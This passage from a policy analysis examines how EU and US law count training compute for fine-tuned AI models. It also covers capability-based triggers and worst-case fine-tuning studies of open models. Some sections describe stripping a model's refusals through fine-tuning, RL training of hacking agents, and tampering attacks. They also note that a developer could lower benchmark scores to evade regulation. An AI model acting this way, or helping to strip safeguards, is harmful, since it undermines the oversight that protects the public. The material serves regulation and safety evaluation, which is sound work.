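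Many models that people call open would fail these conditions. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, or if large companies need a separate licence. The guidelines allow identity checks on users and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety. A provider may sell support only if the model works without it. Collecting users' personal data in return for access generally counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security.

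The exemption doesn't require a provider to publish RL environments, reward code or a recipe. The Commission reasons that an open model with public weights is already transparent, so the exemption removes the duty to document the training process for authorities. If a company used secret tasks to train an open model into an agent and released the weights, outsiders could test the agent but might learn little about how it had been trained. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content, because open weights don't reveal much about the data.

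A model built on an exempt open model does not inherit the exemption. Anyone may turn an open model into a closed product, as Cursor did with Composer, but the new model must meet the exemption's conditions itself. Composer doesn't qualify because its weights are not public. Even if Cursor released them, Composer would not be exempt if its total training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, because the exemption never covers systemic-risk models.

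Supporters of open models can fairly say that this arrangement protects universities and small companies from paperwork. Its weakness is that the duties increase sharply at the systemic-risk threshold. An open provider that reaches it must take on all the duties, even though it can no longer withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require risk reduction, and order a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

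The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Huxiu reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers. The Commission has not published the full list, so it is unknown whether any company received a request as a downstream modifier.

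Finding modifiers could be hard because providers estimate their own compute, and outsiders may not know which base model they used. Cursor disclosed Composer 2's base model and its share of the compute only after the model's origin became a public issue. The AI Office now has tools for whistleblowers and for complaints, which could alert it to such cases. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With so few people, it will probably focus on the largest providers first.

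The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies and delays parts of the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. Much of the public argument was about its delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Its amendments, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), do not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10^25 threshold and the duties of model providers.

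The Omnibus may still change who supervises a large modifier. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose model and application come from the same provider or corporate group. If Cursor is Composer's provider, the AI Office would therefore supervise both the model and the editor built on it. National authorities would normally supervise the editor if Cursor had stayed below the one-third threshold and Moonshot had remained the model's provider.

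Providers can show compliance by following the GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, but only formal European standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked for any such standards on GPAI models. A modifier that doesn't follow the code has to explain its own method to the AI Office and can expect more questions.

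### Whether the thresholds have changed

The Commission's Q&A page still gave both figures, one third and 10^25, in April 2026. No later revision has turned up, so they appear to remain in force in December. The Commission can change the guidelines by itself, but to change the 10^25 threshold it must adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes it necessary, for example when better algorithms or hardware change what a given amount of compute can produce.

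Developers use more compute every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. But developers also get more capability from the same compute, and RL adds abilities that pretraining compute predicts poorly. These are reasons to lower the threshold or rely more on tests of what models can do.

Raising the threshold would also relax the test for some modifiers. The fallback for systemic-risk models is a third of the threshold in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the fallback would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Composer 2, at about 2.4 × 10^25, would no longer fall under the presumption. Cursor would still be its provider under the one-third rule, but its duties would be limited to documentation, copyright and, because it is based outside the EU, appointing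 a representative there.

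## Compute thresholds in US law and the dispute over them

American lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Composer 2, at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below the American threshold. Two state laws now use the 10^26 figure, and both leave some doubt about who is responsible when one company further trains another company's model.

### The executive order and SB 1047

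The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more compute than that. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. According to Epoch AI, the count included pretraining and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. The order had no separate rule for someone who further trained another developer's model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

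California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, did have such a rule. The text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a public archive of AI legislation. A developer could come under the bill in two ways:

- **By training a model** with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million.
- **By fine-tuning a model the bill already covered**, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

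At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so in practice the fine-tuning test would have depended on compute, not cost.

A company that met the bill's fine-tuning threshold would have taken on all of a developer's duties, including a safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down and annual audits. If the company fell below the threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that modified copies ("derivatives" in the bill) did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Open-source developers objected strongly because they cannot control what strangers do with downloaded weights. The bill did limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Read literally, it also counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That may have been a drafting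 slip, since cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 used a relative test. A fine-tuned model would have stopped counting as a derivative once the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original compute (Mowshowitz, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*). The European Commission's later one-third rule works in much the same way.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts to propose a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

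### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act count

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose information. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts computing "for the original training run and for any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning", and for other material changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The clause includes reinforcement learning and doesn't limit the count to weight updates, so rollouts probably count too. On this point, the clause is clearer than the Commission's narrow definition for ordinary models.

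New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's SB 53. The clause on counting compute in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is the same as SB 53's.

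The amendments also removed a rule on distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Neither state now has such a rule. A student model trained from scratch on a frontier model's answers is not obviously a modification of that model, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count toward the student's total.

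Both laws put most of their duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts, such as intended uses, about each new or substantially modified model and report serious safety incidents. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these transparency rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

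### A small run on a very large base

Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and gives it an RL run the size of DeepSWE's, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The run adds roughly 0.01% to the total. Whether the company becomes a frontier developer depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the company's total.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that SB 53 seems to count the base model's compute toward the modified model's total. On this cumulative reading, the modified model is above 10^26 operations and the company that modified it is a frontier developer, however little compute it added.

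*More on SB 53*, an essay written before the bill passed, takes the opposite view. Under the bill, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The essay concludes that only a person's own compute counts, so people who fine-tune someone else's model have no duties. A reader objected in the comments that the clause on how to count compute expressly includes the original training run.

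The own-compute reading has the better argument for a small modifier. If training any frontier model were enough, the words about what the person has used would add nothing, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make words redundant. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the reader's objection is serious, because the threshold the person must meet includes the counting clause. No court ruling or official guidance on the question has turned up.

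Rules that look at the size of the modification give a clear answer in this case:

| Rule | Compute the modifier must add | Does the small run bring the company in? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, cumulative reading | Any amount | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE, own-compute reading | More than 10^26 | No |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25, costing over $10 million | No |
| Early draft of SB 1047 | More than 25% of the base, or 3 × 10^25 | No |
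| EU one-third rule | More than a third of the base, or 4 × 10^25 | No |

At the other extreme, the own-compute reading would, oddly, let a company add 9 × 10^25 operations to a downloaded model without becoming a frontier developer. That is nearly three times what Cursor seems to have used for Composer 2.5.

Probably few people have faced the question yet, because it arises only when the base model is downloadable and was trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2025 the Commerce Department knew of no such model. Open models have grown since then, but most are probably still well below the threshold. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained on about 30 trillion tokens and uses 32 billion parameters for each token. A model trained on the same number of tokens would have to use about 560 billion parameters for each one to reach 10^26.

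The stakes are also low for a small company, whose main duty would be to publish a page of basic facts, but they are higher for a large company outside the AI industry. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb customized a Qwen model for customer service by fine-tuning one that was above the threshold, the cumulative reading could make it a large frontier developer, and it would then need a framework for catastrophic risk.

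*More on SB 53* also raised the concern that the original developer might have to publish a new report whenever someone else substantially modified its model. That seems unlikely under the final text, because the duty applies to a frontier developer when it deploys the modified version, and the original developer does not deploy someone else's copy.

### Federal preemption

A federal law could override both acts, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. No federal law overriding either act has turned up, so as of December 2026, SB 53 appears to remain in force and the RAISE Act appears on track to take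 effect in January 2027.

Both states also let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. That would not change the definition of a frontier model.

### Why regulators count compute

The fullest defence of these thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, in which Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute works well as a first filter. A company plans a large training run in advance, so it can estimate the compute and take precautions before the model exists, whereas it can test the model's capabilities only afterwards.

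Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A developer could lower a model's score to avoid regulation without making the model less useful, but using less compute with a given training method generally produces a weaker model. Cloud companies can check how many chips a customer used without seeing its data or code. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

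Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect measure of risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with risk. The relationship weakens with each step. If each of these three correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only 0.8^3, or about 0.5. They therefore want the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the required safeguards to depend on the test results. American environmental regulators similarly measure the concentration of a contaminant to decide whether a site needs a full risk assessment.

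They also recommend counting only pretraining compute, which neither state does. They argued that research on scaling had tied performance to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and that developers would otherwise have to repeat the measurement for every fine-tuned version. The 1% figure no longer holds for every model, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 2 show. Repeated measurement is a more pressing concern now that so many people fine-tune open models.

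Independent checks of reported training compute remain mostly theoretical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, American and British approaches all depended on developers' own reports and had no technical means of confirming the figures. Reinforcement learning makes those reports harder to check, because compute estimates based on chip-hours and on tokens can differ widely, as they did for DeepSWE.

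### More ability from less training

Critics of compute thresholds point out that RL can improve a model much more than the same compute spent on pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with a little extra training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch thinks spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

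This comparison overstates what RL did by itself, because o1 also spends more compute on each answer. Ord also has a more theoretical reason to doubt that such gains can continue. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took 50,000 tokens, whereas in pretraining the model learns from every token.

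The two claims are compatible. RL started at a very small scale, so the first runs could bring out abilities that pretraining had already made possible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly.

The early gains matter most for a rule on modifiers. Even if Ord is right that a laboratory's next tenfold increase in compute will bring little improvement, a newcomer can still achieve the early gains on an open model with little compute, as DeepSWE's developers did.

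### Compute spent after training

A threshold on training compute also ignores how much computation a model uses when people run it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites estimates that ten times more compute per task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. If that held across four such increases, using 10,000 times more compute per task would be worth

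3^4 to 10^4, or about 80 to 10,000 times more pretraining.

Ord's example is within this range. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more compute on a task and perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, even though its training compute is far below the American threshold.

Few people could afford to use this much compute at deployment for everyday work, and the improvement often levels off after a few tenfold increases. But someone planning one cyberattack may need only a few very good answers. Ord thinks heavy use of compute at deployment could increase this kind of misuse, even though it would make open models less important overall, because free weights save little when running them is the main expense.

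*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) expands on the criticism by listing ways to build a powerful system while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using more compute on each task. Ansari goes further than Ord and rejects the claim that training compute determines ability at the frontier, but still considers thresholds useful for initial screening. Ord similarly expects the most capable models to be ones trained with a lot of compute, since they also benefit from extra compute at deployment.

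Better training methods weaken fixed thresholds as well. If the same ability takes *g* times less compute each year, then after *t* years a model needs only

10^26 ÷ g^t

operations to do what once took 10^26. With *g* = 3, for example, the figure falls to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. Composer 2.5 suggests that the problem is no longer hypothetical. Its total was only about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, yet it reportedly matched leading closed models on coding benchmarks. Coding is the field for which Cursor trained it, so this is weaker evidence about general ability.

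### Five proposed repairs

Under **cumulative counting**, a company could not avoid the law by starting from someone else's model, as it can under the own-compute reading, and successive modifiers could not each restart the count at zero. Without further limits, though, the law would cover a small group as soon as it fine-tuned a base model above the threshold. The group might not know it was covered, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. Curl suggests counting cumulatively but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would exclude Airbnb.

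A minimum contribution would be simpler. If B is the base model's compute and M the modifier's, the law could apply only when

B + M > 10^26 and M > m

where *m* is a fixed amount, such as SB 1047's 3 × 10^25, or a share of B. A small group would be far below any likely minimum. So would one that trained a model on hacking tasks.

**Giving RL extra weight** is a response to its larger effect per operation. The total would become

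C = C_pretraining + w × C_RL

Choosing *w* is difficult. Training DeepSWE's base model took about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so *w* would have to be about 7,100 for the finished agent to reach 10^26. At that weight, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run alone would count as ten times the threshold. A moderate weight, such as 10, would leave a small group's status unchanged and mainly affect companies with very large RL budgets. If RL brings diminishing returns, the right weight also falls as a run gets longer. Epoch AI doubts that anyone yet understands the combined effect of different kinds of training compute well enough to build a robust measure.

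Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models that have also learned to use long reasoning. This would cover far more small developers. Qwen3-32B took more than 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, so a group that trained it into an agent could come under the rule if the base model's compute counted. Ord acknowledges that a second threshold would complicate the law and blur a line that is useful because it is clear.

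**Regular revision** already exists in a weak form in both state laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under the statute, the department can only advise the legislature, though Curl writes that it can update the definition itself. New York's new AI office will recommend changes from 2028. It can also write rules to implement the act, so it could clarify sooner whether someone who modifies a model has to count the base model's compute.

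As in the EU, there are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler add that cheaper chips bring more small developers above it, which is a reason to raise it. For a small group, a higher threshold would remove most doubt about open models. A lower threshold would cover more of those models and, on the cumulative reading, could make the group a frontier developer the next time it fine-tuned a model it had used for years.

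**A threshold that follows the frontier** would adjust without a new vote. For instance, the law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. California's department already has to consider how to keep the definition focused on frontier models, and the abandoned American control on model weights used a moving figure tied to the best published model. Small groups would nearly always be exempt, because the threshold would rise with the largest laboratories' budgets.

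The main objection is that a model doesn't become harmless when a larger one appears. If a model can help make a biological weapon today, it can still do so after the threshold rises above it. Defences may have improved by then, but the formula would not measure that. Officials would also need to know how much compute the largest training run used, which leading laboratories now rarely disclose.

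**Duties on large developers** would make the exact compute count less important. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one way to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute, and Ord sees a further benefit for transparency. A laboratory can improve a model internally for months without releasing it, so a rule that applies to the company could reveal more than one that applies only once a product is released.

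SB 53 and the RAISE Act are already partly developer-based because they include a $500 million revenue test. New York moved further in this direction when it amended the RAISE Act to define large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But both laws still apply only to developers of frontier models. A purely developer-based rule would drop that condition and cover a company because of its size or its spending on AI.

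Revenue is a poor measure of AI activity. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. It also argues that being trained by a small company does not make a model safer. Spending on AI research would be a better test, since it would exclude retailers and include well-funded laboratories with few customers.

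A small group fine-tuning an open model would have no duties under such a rule unless a large company controlled it. That protects the researchers and startups that benefit most from open weights, but it also means nobody would have to assess a dangerous agent that the group built cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

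## Obligations triggered by what a model can do

A small training run on hacking tasks can produce a dangerous agent while using far less compute than the EU's one-third threshold. A capability-based trigger could cover the company that trained the agent, but only if testing detects the new skill.

### What the rule has to specify

A regulator writing such a rule has to settle six things. The right-hand column is an invented example for hacking agents.

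| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Attacking a company's network without human help |
| Test | 40 simulated networks that the modifier has never seen |
| Score | Success on at least eight, and on at least four more than the base model |
| Tester | The modifier, with an outside laboratory repeating close results |
| Time | Before anyone outside the company receives the model |
| Duty | Notify the authority and keep the weights private until it has reviewed the results |

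The example sets two conditions for the score because either one alone would give odd results. If S₀ is the base model's score and S₁ the modified model's, duties begin when

S₁ ≥ T and S₁ − S₀ ≥ d

where T is the minimum score and d the minimum improvement. Without the second condition, someone who taught an already dangerous model to write better Danish would take on duties for a skill it already had. Without the first, so would someone who took a model from hopeless to merely bad at hacking. Several modifiers in a row could each stay below d, so the comparison should be with the first model in the chain.

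Small tests also leave a lot of room for chance. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the leading American models produced full exploits on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the tasks are a fair sample, the margin of error on 20 out of 41 is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points either way. Even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A legal threshold of 5% would mean little on a test of this size.

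Whoever runs the test also makes choices that can decide the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no one requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A capability-based trigger would need at least this visibility, since a modifier who stops testing early may never get a result that reaches the threshold.

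### Measuring how much a model has changed

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed proposal for measuring a modification. It discusses when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiment, and they did not set a threshold, which they regard as mostly a policy choice.

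Their preferred measure compares the two models' capability profiles. The profiles come from a companion study. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start with 14 cognitive abilities and reduce them to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

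Each test question carries a rating of how much it demands in each domain. A model's level in a domain is roughly the highest demand it can usually meet. The distance between the original and the modified model is then

distance = sum over the four domains of |original level − modified level|

If the levels change from (3.0, 3.0, 2.5, 3.0) to (3.2, 3.0, 2.6, 3.6), the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest difference, here 0.6, but they prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If one company raises a level by 0.4 and then another raises it by 0.5, the total is 0.9, so a regulator could keep track of a chain of small modifications. But the sum counts losses the same as gains, so a model that became worse at arithmetic could be as far from the original as one that became able to plan an attack.

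Another option compares individual answers. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA) measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy would produce anyway:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were otherwise independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3, or 52%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A value of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

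The two measures can give different results. A modified model might answer many questions differently without being more capable overall. It might also answer every easy question as before but solve a group of harder ones that the original could not.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. They acknowledge that profiles miss modifications that improve a model on only a few tasks. This gap is serious for agent training, since training on hacking tasks may produce this kind of narrow improvement. CAPA could focus on hacking questions, but its standard form needs multiple-choice tests, and an agent's skill shows in long attempts at tasks using tools. The framework also excludes better prompts and scaffolding (software that organises an agent's work), because they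 improve results without altering the model.

Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the study also considers predicting the change from the modification itself. Possible predictors are its cost, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and how much it alters the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose an experiment to find out which of them work:

1. Choose one method of modification and the quantities that describe it.
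2. Apply it to several models, varying those quantities systematically.
3. Compare each model's capability profile before and after.
4. If the quantities predict the change well, set a threshold for them that corresponds to the chosen threshold for the profile.

We have found no such experiment on agentic RL. One would probably show that compute predicts risk poorly, because the same number of chip-hours can train a model for office work or for hacking. The subject of the training tasks might be a better predictor, and a modifier knows it before training begins.

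### A compute threshold with a scan for risks

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would start from the likely consequences of a modification instead of a test score. Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg studies operations management at Oxford. They reject a rule that presumes every fine-tuning run to be substantial until tests prove otherwise, because small companies could not cope with it. They also reject compute alone, because a small run can change a model's risks. Their compute and consequence scanning (CCS) test makes a modifier a provider if

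modification compute > ⅓ × original compute, **or** the scan finds a major new or increased risk.

The scan comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. The modifier considers everyone the model could affect. For a hacking agent, the modifier would note that the training tasks teach it to break into systems and that a leaked copy could harm the systems' owners, who might not notice.

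Hacker and Holweg expect that fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, but that fine-tuning on hate speech or changing the weights to remove a model's refusals would not. They also give the example of a model that falsely accuses people of crimes after training on news reports. This makes the test very broad, since few modifiers could rule out every false statement about a real person. They also regard RL from human or AI feedback as generally a substantial modification. If regulators took the same view of RL with test suites, almost everyone who trains an agent would become a provider.

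The two scholars would soften this result with duties that fall between the full set and none. A company that makes a substantial modification would evaluate the risks before release, while one that makes a minor change would write an internal analysis and keep records. Companies would run the same tests on the base model and the modified one to see which of them a problem came from. Small businesses could rely on templates and codes of conduct.

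A provider could also have to pay damages. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same test should decide whether a modifier counts as a provider and whether it is liable as a manufacturer. A single test would be simpler, but it would give a modifier who fills in the scan a financial reason to avoid finding anything.

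One reason for the scan is that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody expected, which is partly why Hacker and Holweg reject a compute-only rule. But a person filling in a form cannot list unexpected effects, so that problem calls for testing. The scan is more useful when the danger is obvious from the training tasks, as it is for a hacking agent.

The scholars were responding to the AI Office's consultation draft. By their account, the draft would also have treated a modifier as a provider when its training first pushed the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP. That rule would have covered modifiers who cross that level without adding a third of the original compute, but the final guidelines do not state it explicitly.

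### Designation under Annex XIII

The AI Act already has a capability-based trigger for its heaviest duties. Under *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if appropriate tests show that it has "high impact capabilities". Passing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that the model has them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel.

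Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must take into account. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria cover benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use) and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

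A small hacking agent would score low on most of these criteria because it has few parameters, little training compute and few users. Only its autonomy, tools and test results would favour designation. That might be enough, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. But the Commission would have to conclude that a specialised agent was equivalent to the most advanced general models, and the developer could argue that the agent was bad at everything except hacking.

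Designation is also slow, because somebody has to notice the model and gather evidence. For an agent with public weights, the decision could come after thousands of downloads.

The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to develop this route. It gave low priority to work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). In the same document, it prioritized a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can still designate models, and the panel that can send it alerts held its second regular meeting on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No designation of a fine-tuned model has turned up.

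### Testing by the original developer

Thousands of people may modify a popular open model, so one thorough test before release could cost much less than a test by each of them. OpenAI tried this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by fine-tuning it. The tests accompanying earlier open releases had mostly measured whether the model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a copy that someone has trained not to refuse.

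The team imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but was good at RL and could spend millions of dollars on computing. It trained versions of gpt-oss for biology and hacking, and never released them. It compared them with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Large gains on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
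| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with open models | Generally the most capable, by small margins | Not compared |
| Remaining weakness | Below human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures | Solved no simulated network without hints |

OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold in both fields. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned versions were also below it. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

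The study is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, but it has limits. The training data was fairly small, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other open models. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it published its method and results.

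Wallace and colleagues also warn that if every new open model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the best existing one, a series of harmless-looking steps can reach a high level of risk. At three points per release, ten releases would add 30 points. A trigger therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with earlier releases.

A regulator could use such a study to exempt modifiers. If the original developer has shown that a million dollars' worth of fine-tuning does not make the model dangerous, someone who spends $500 fine-tuning it on coding tasks should not have to repeat the test. The exemption would need an expiry date because training methods improve, and it could cover only the fields the developer tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model, so the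 exemption would depend on experiments like OpenAI's.

### Tests of open models in 2026

We found no developer that published an equally thorough worst-case study of a large open model in 2026. Governments and outside companies have tested several such models, but mostly for what they could do as released.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 early enough for the results to inform Moonshot's release of the weights, but no rule tied the release to the results. According to the agencies, Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The agencies found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks, and Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes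 simulated network attack*.

The security company Irregular got similar results. K3 completed at least one long attack in a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had completed none, but had no verified success on a harder set. A year earlier, every model OpenAI tested had failed on simulated networks when given no hints, so a finding that a model is safe to modify can go out of date quickly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's report on the model, came out 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. It rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. That result would have come too late for a capability-based trigger to delay the release.

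Other researchers study how models behave after tampering. *TamperBench* provides a standard set of fine-tuning and other attacks, which its developers applied to 21 open-weight models. In biology, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to the models' other capabilities, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends that pre-release tests also measure performance after hostile fine-tuning.

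### Cost and screening

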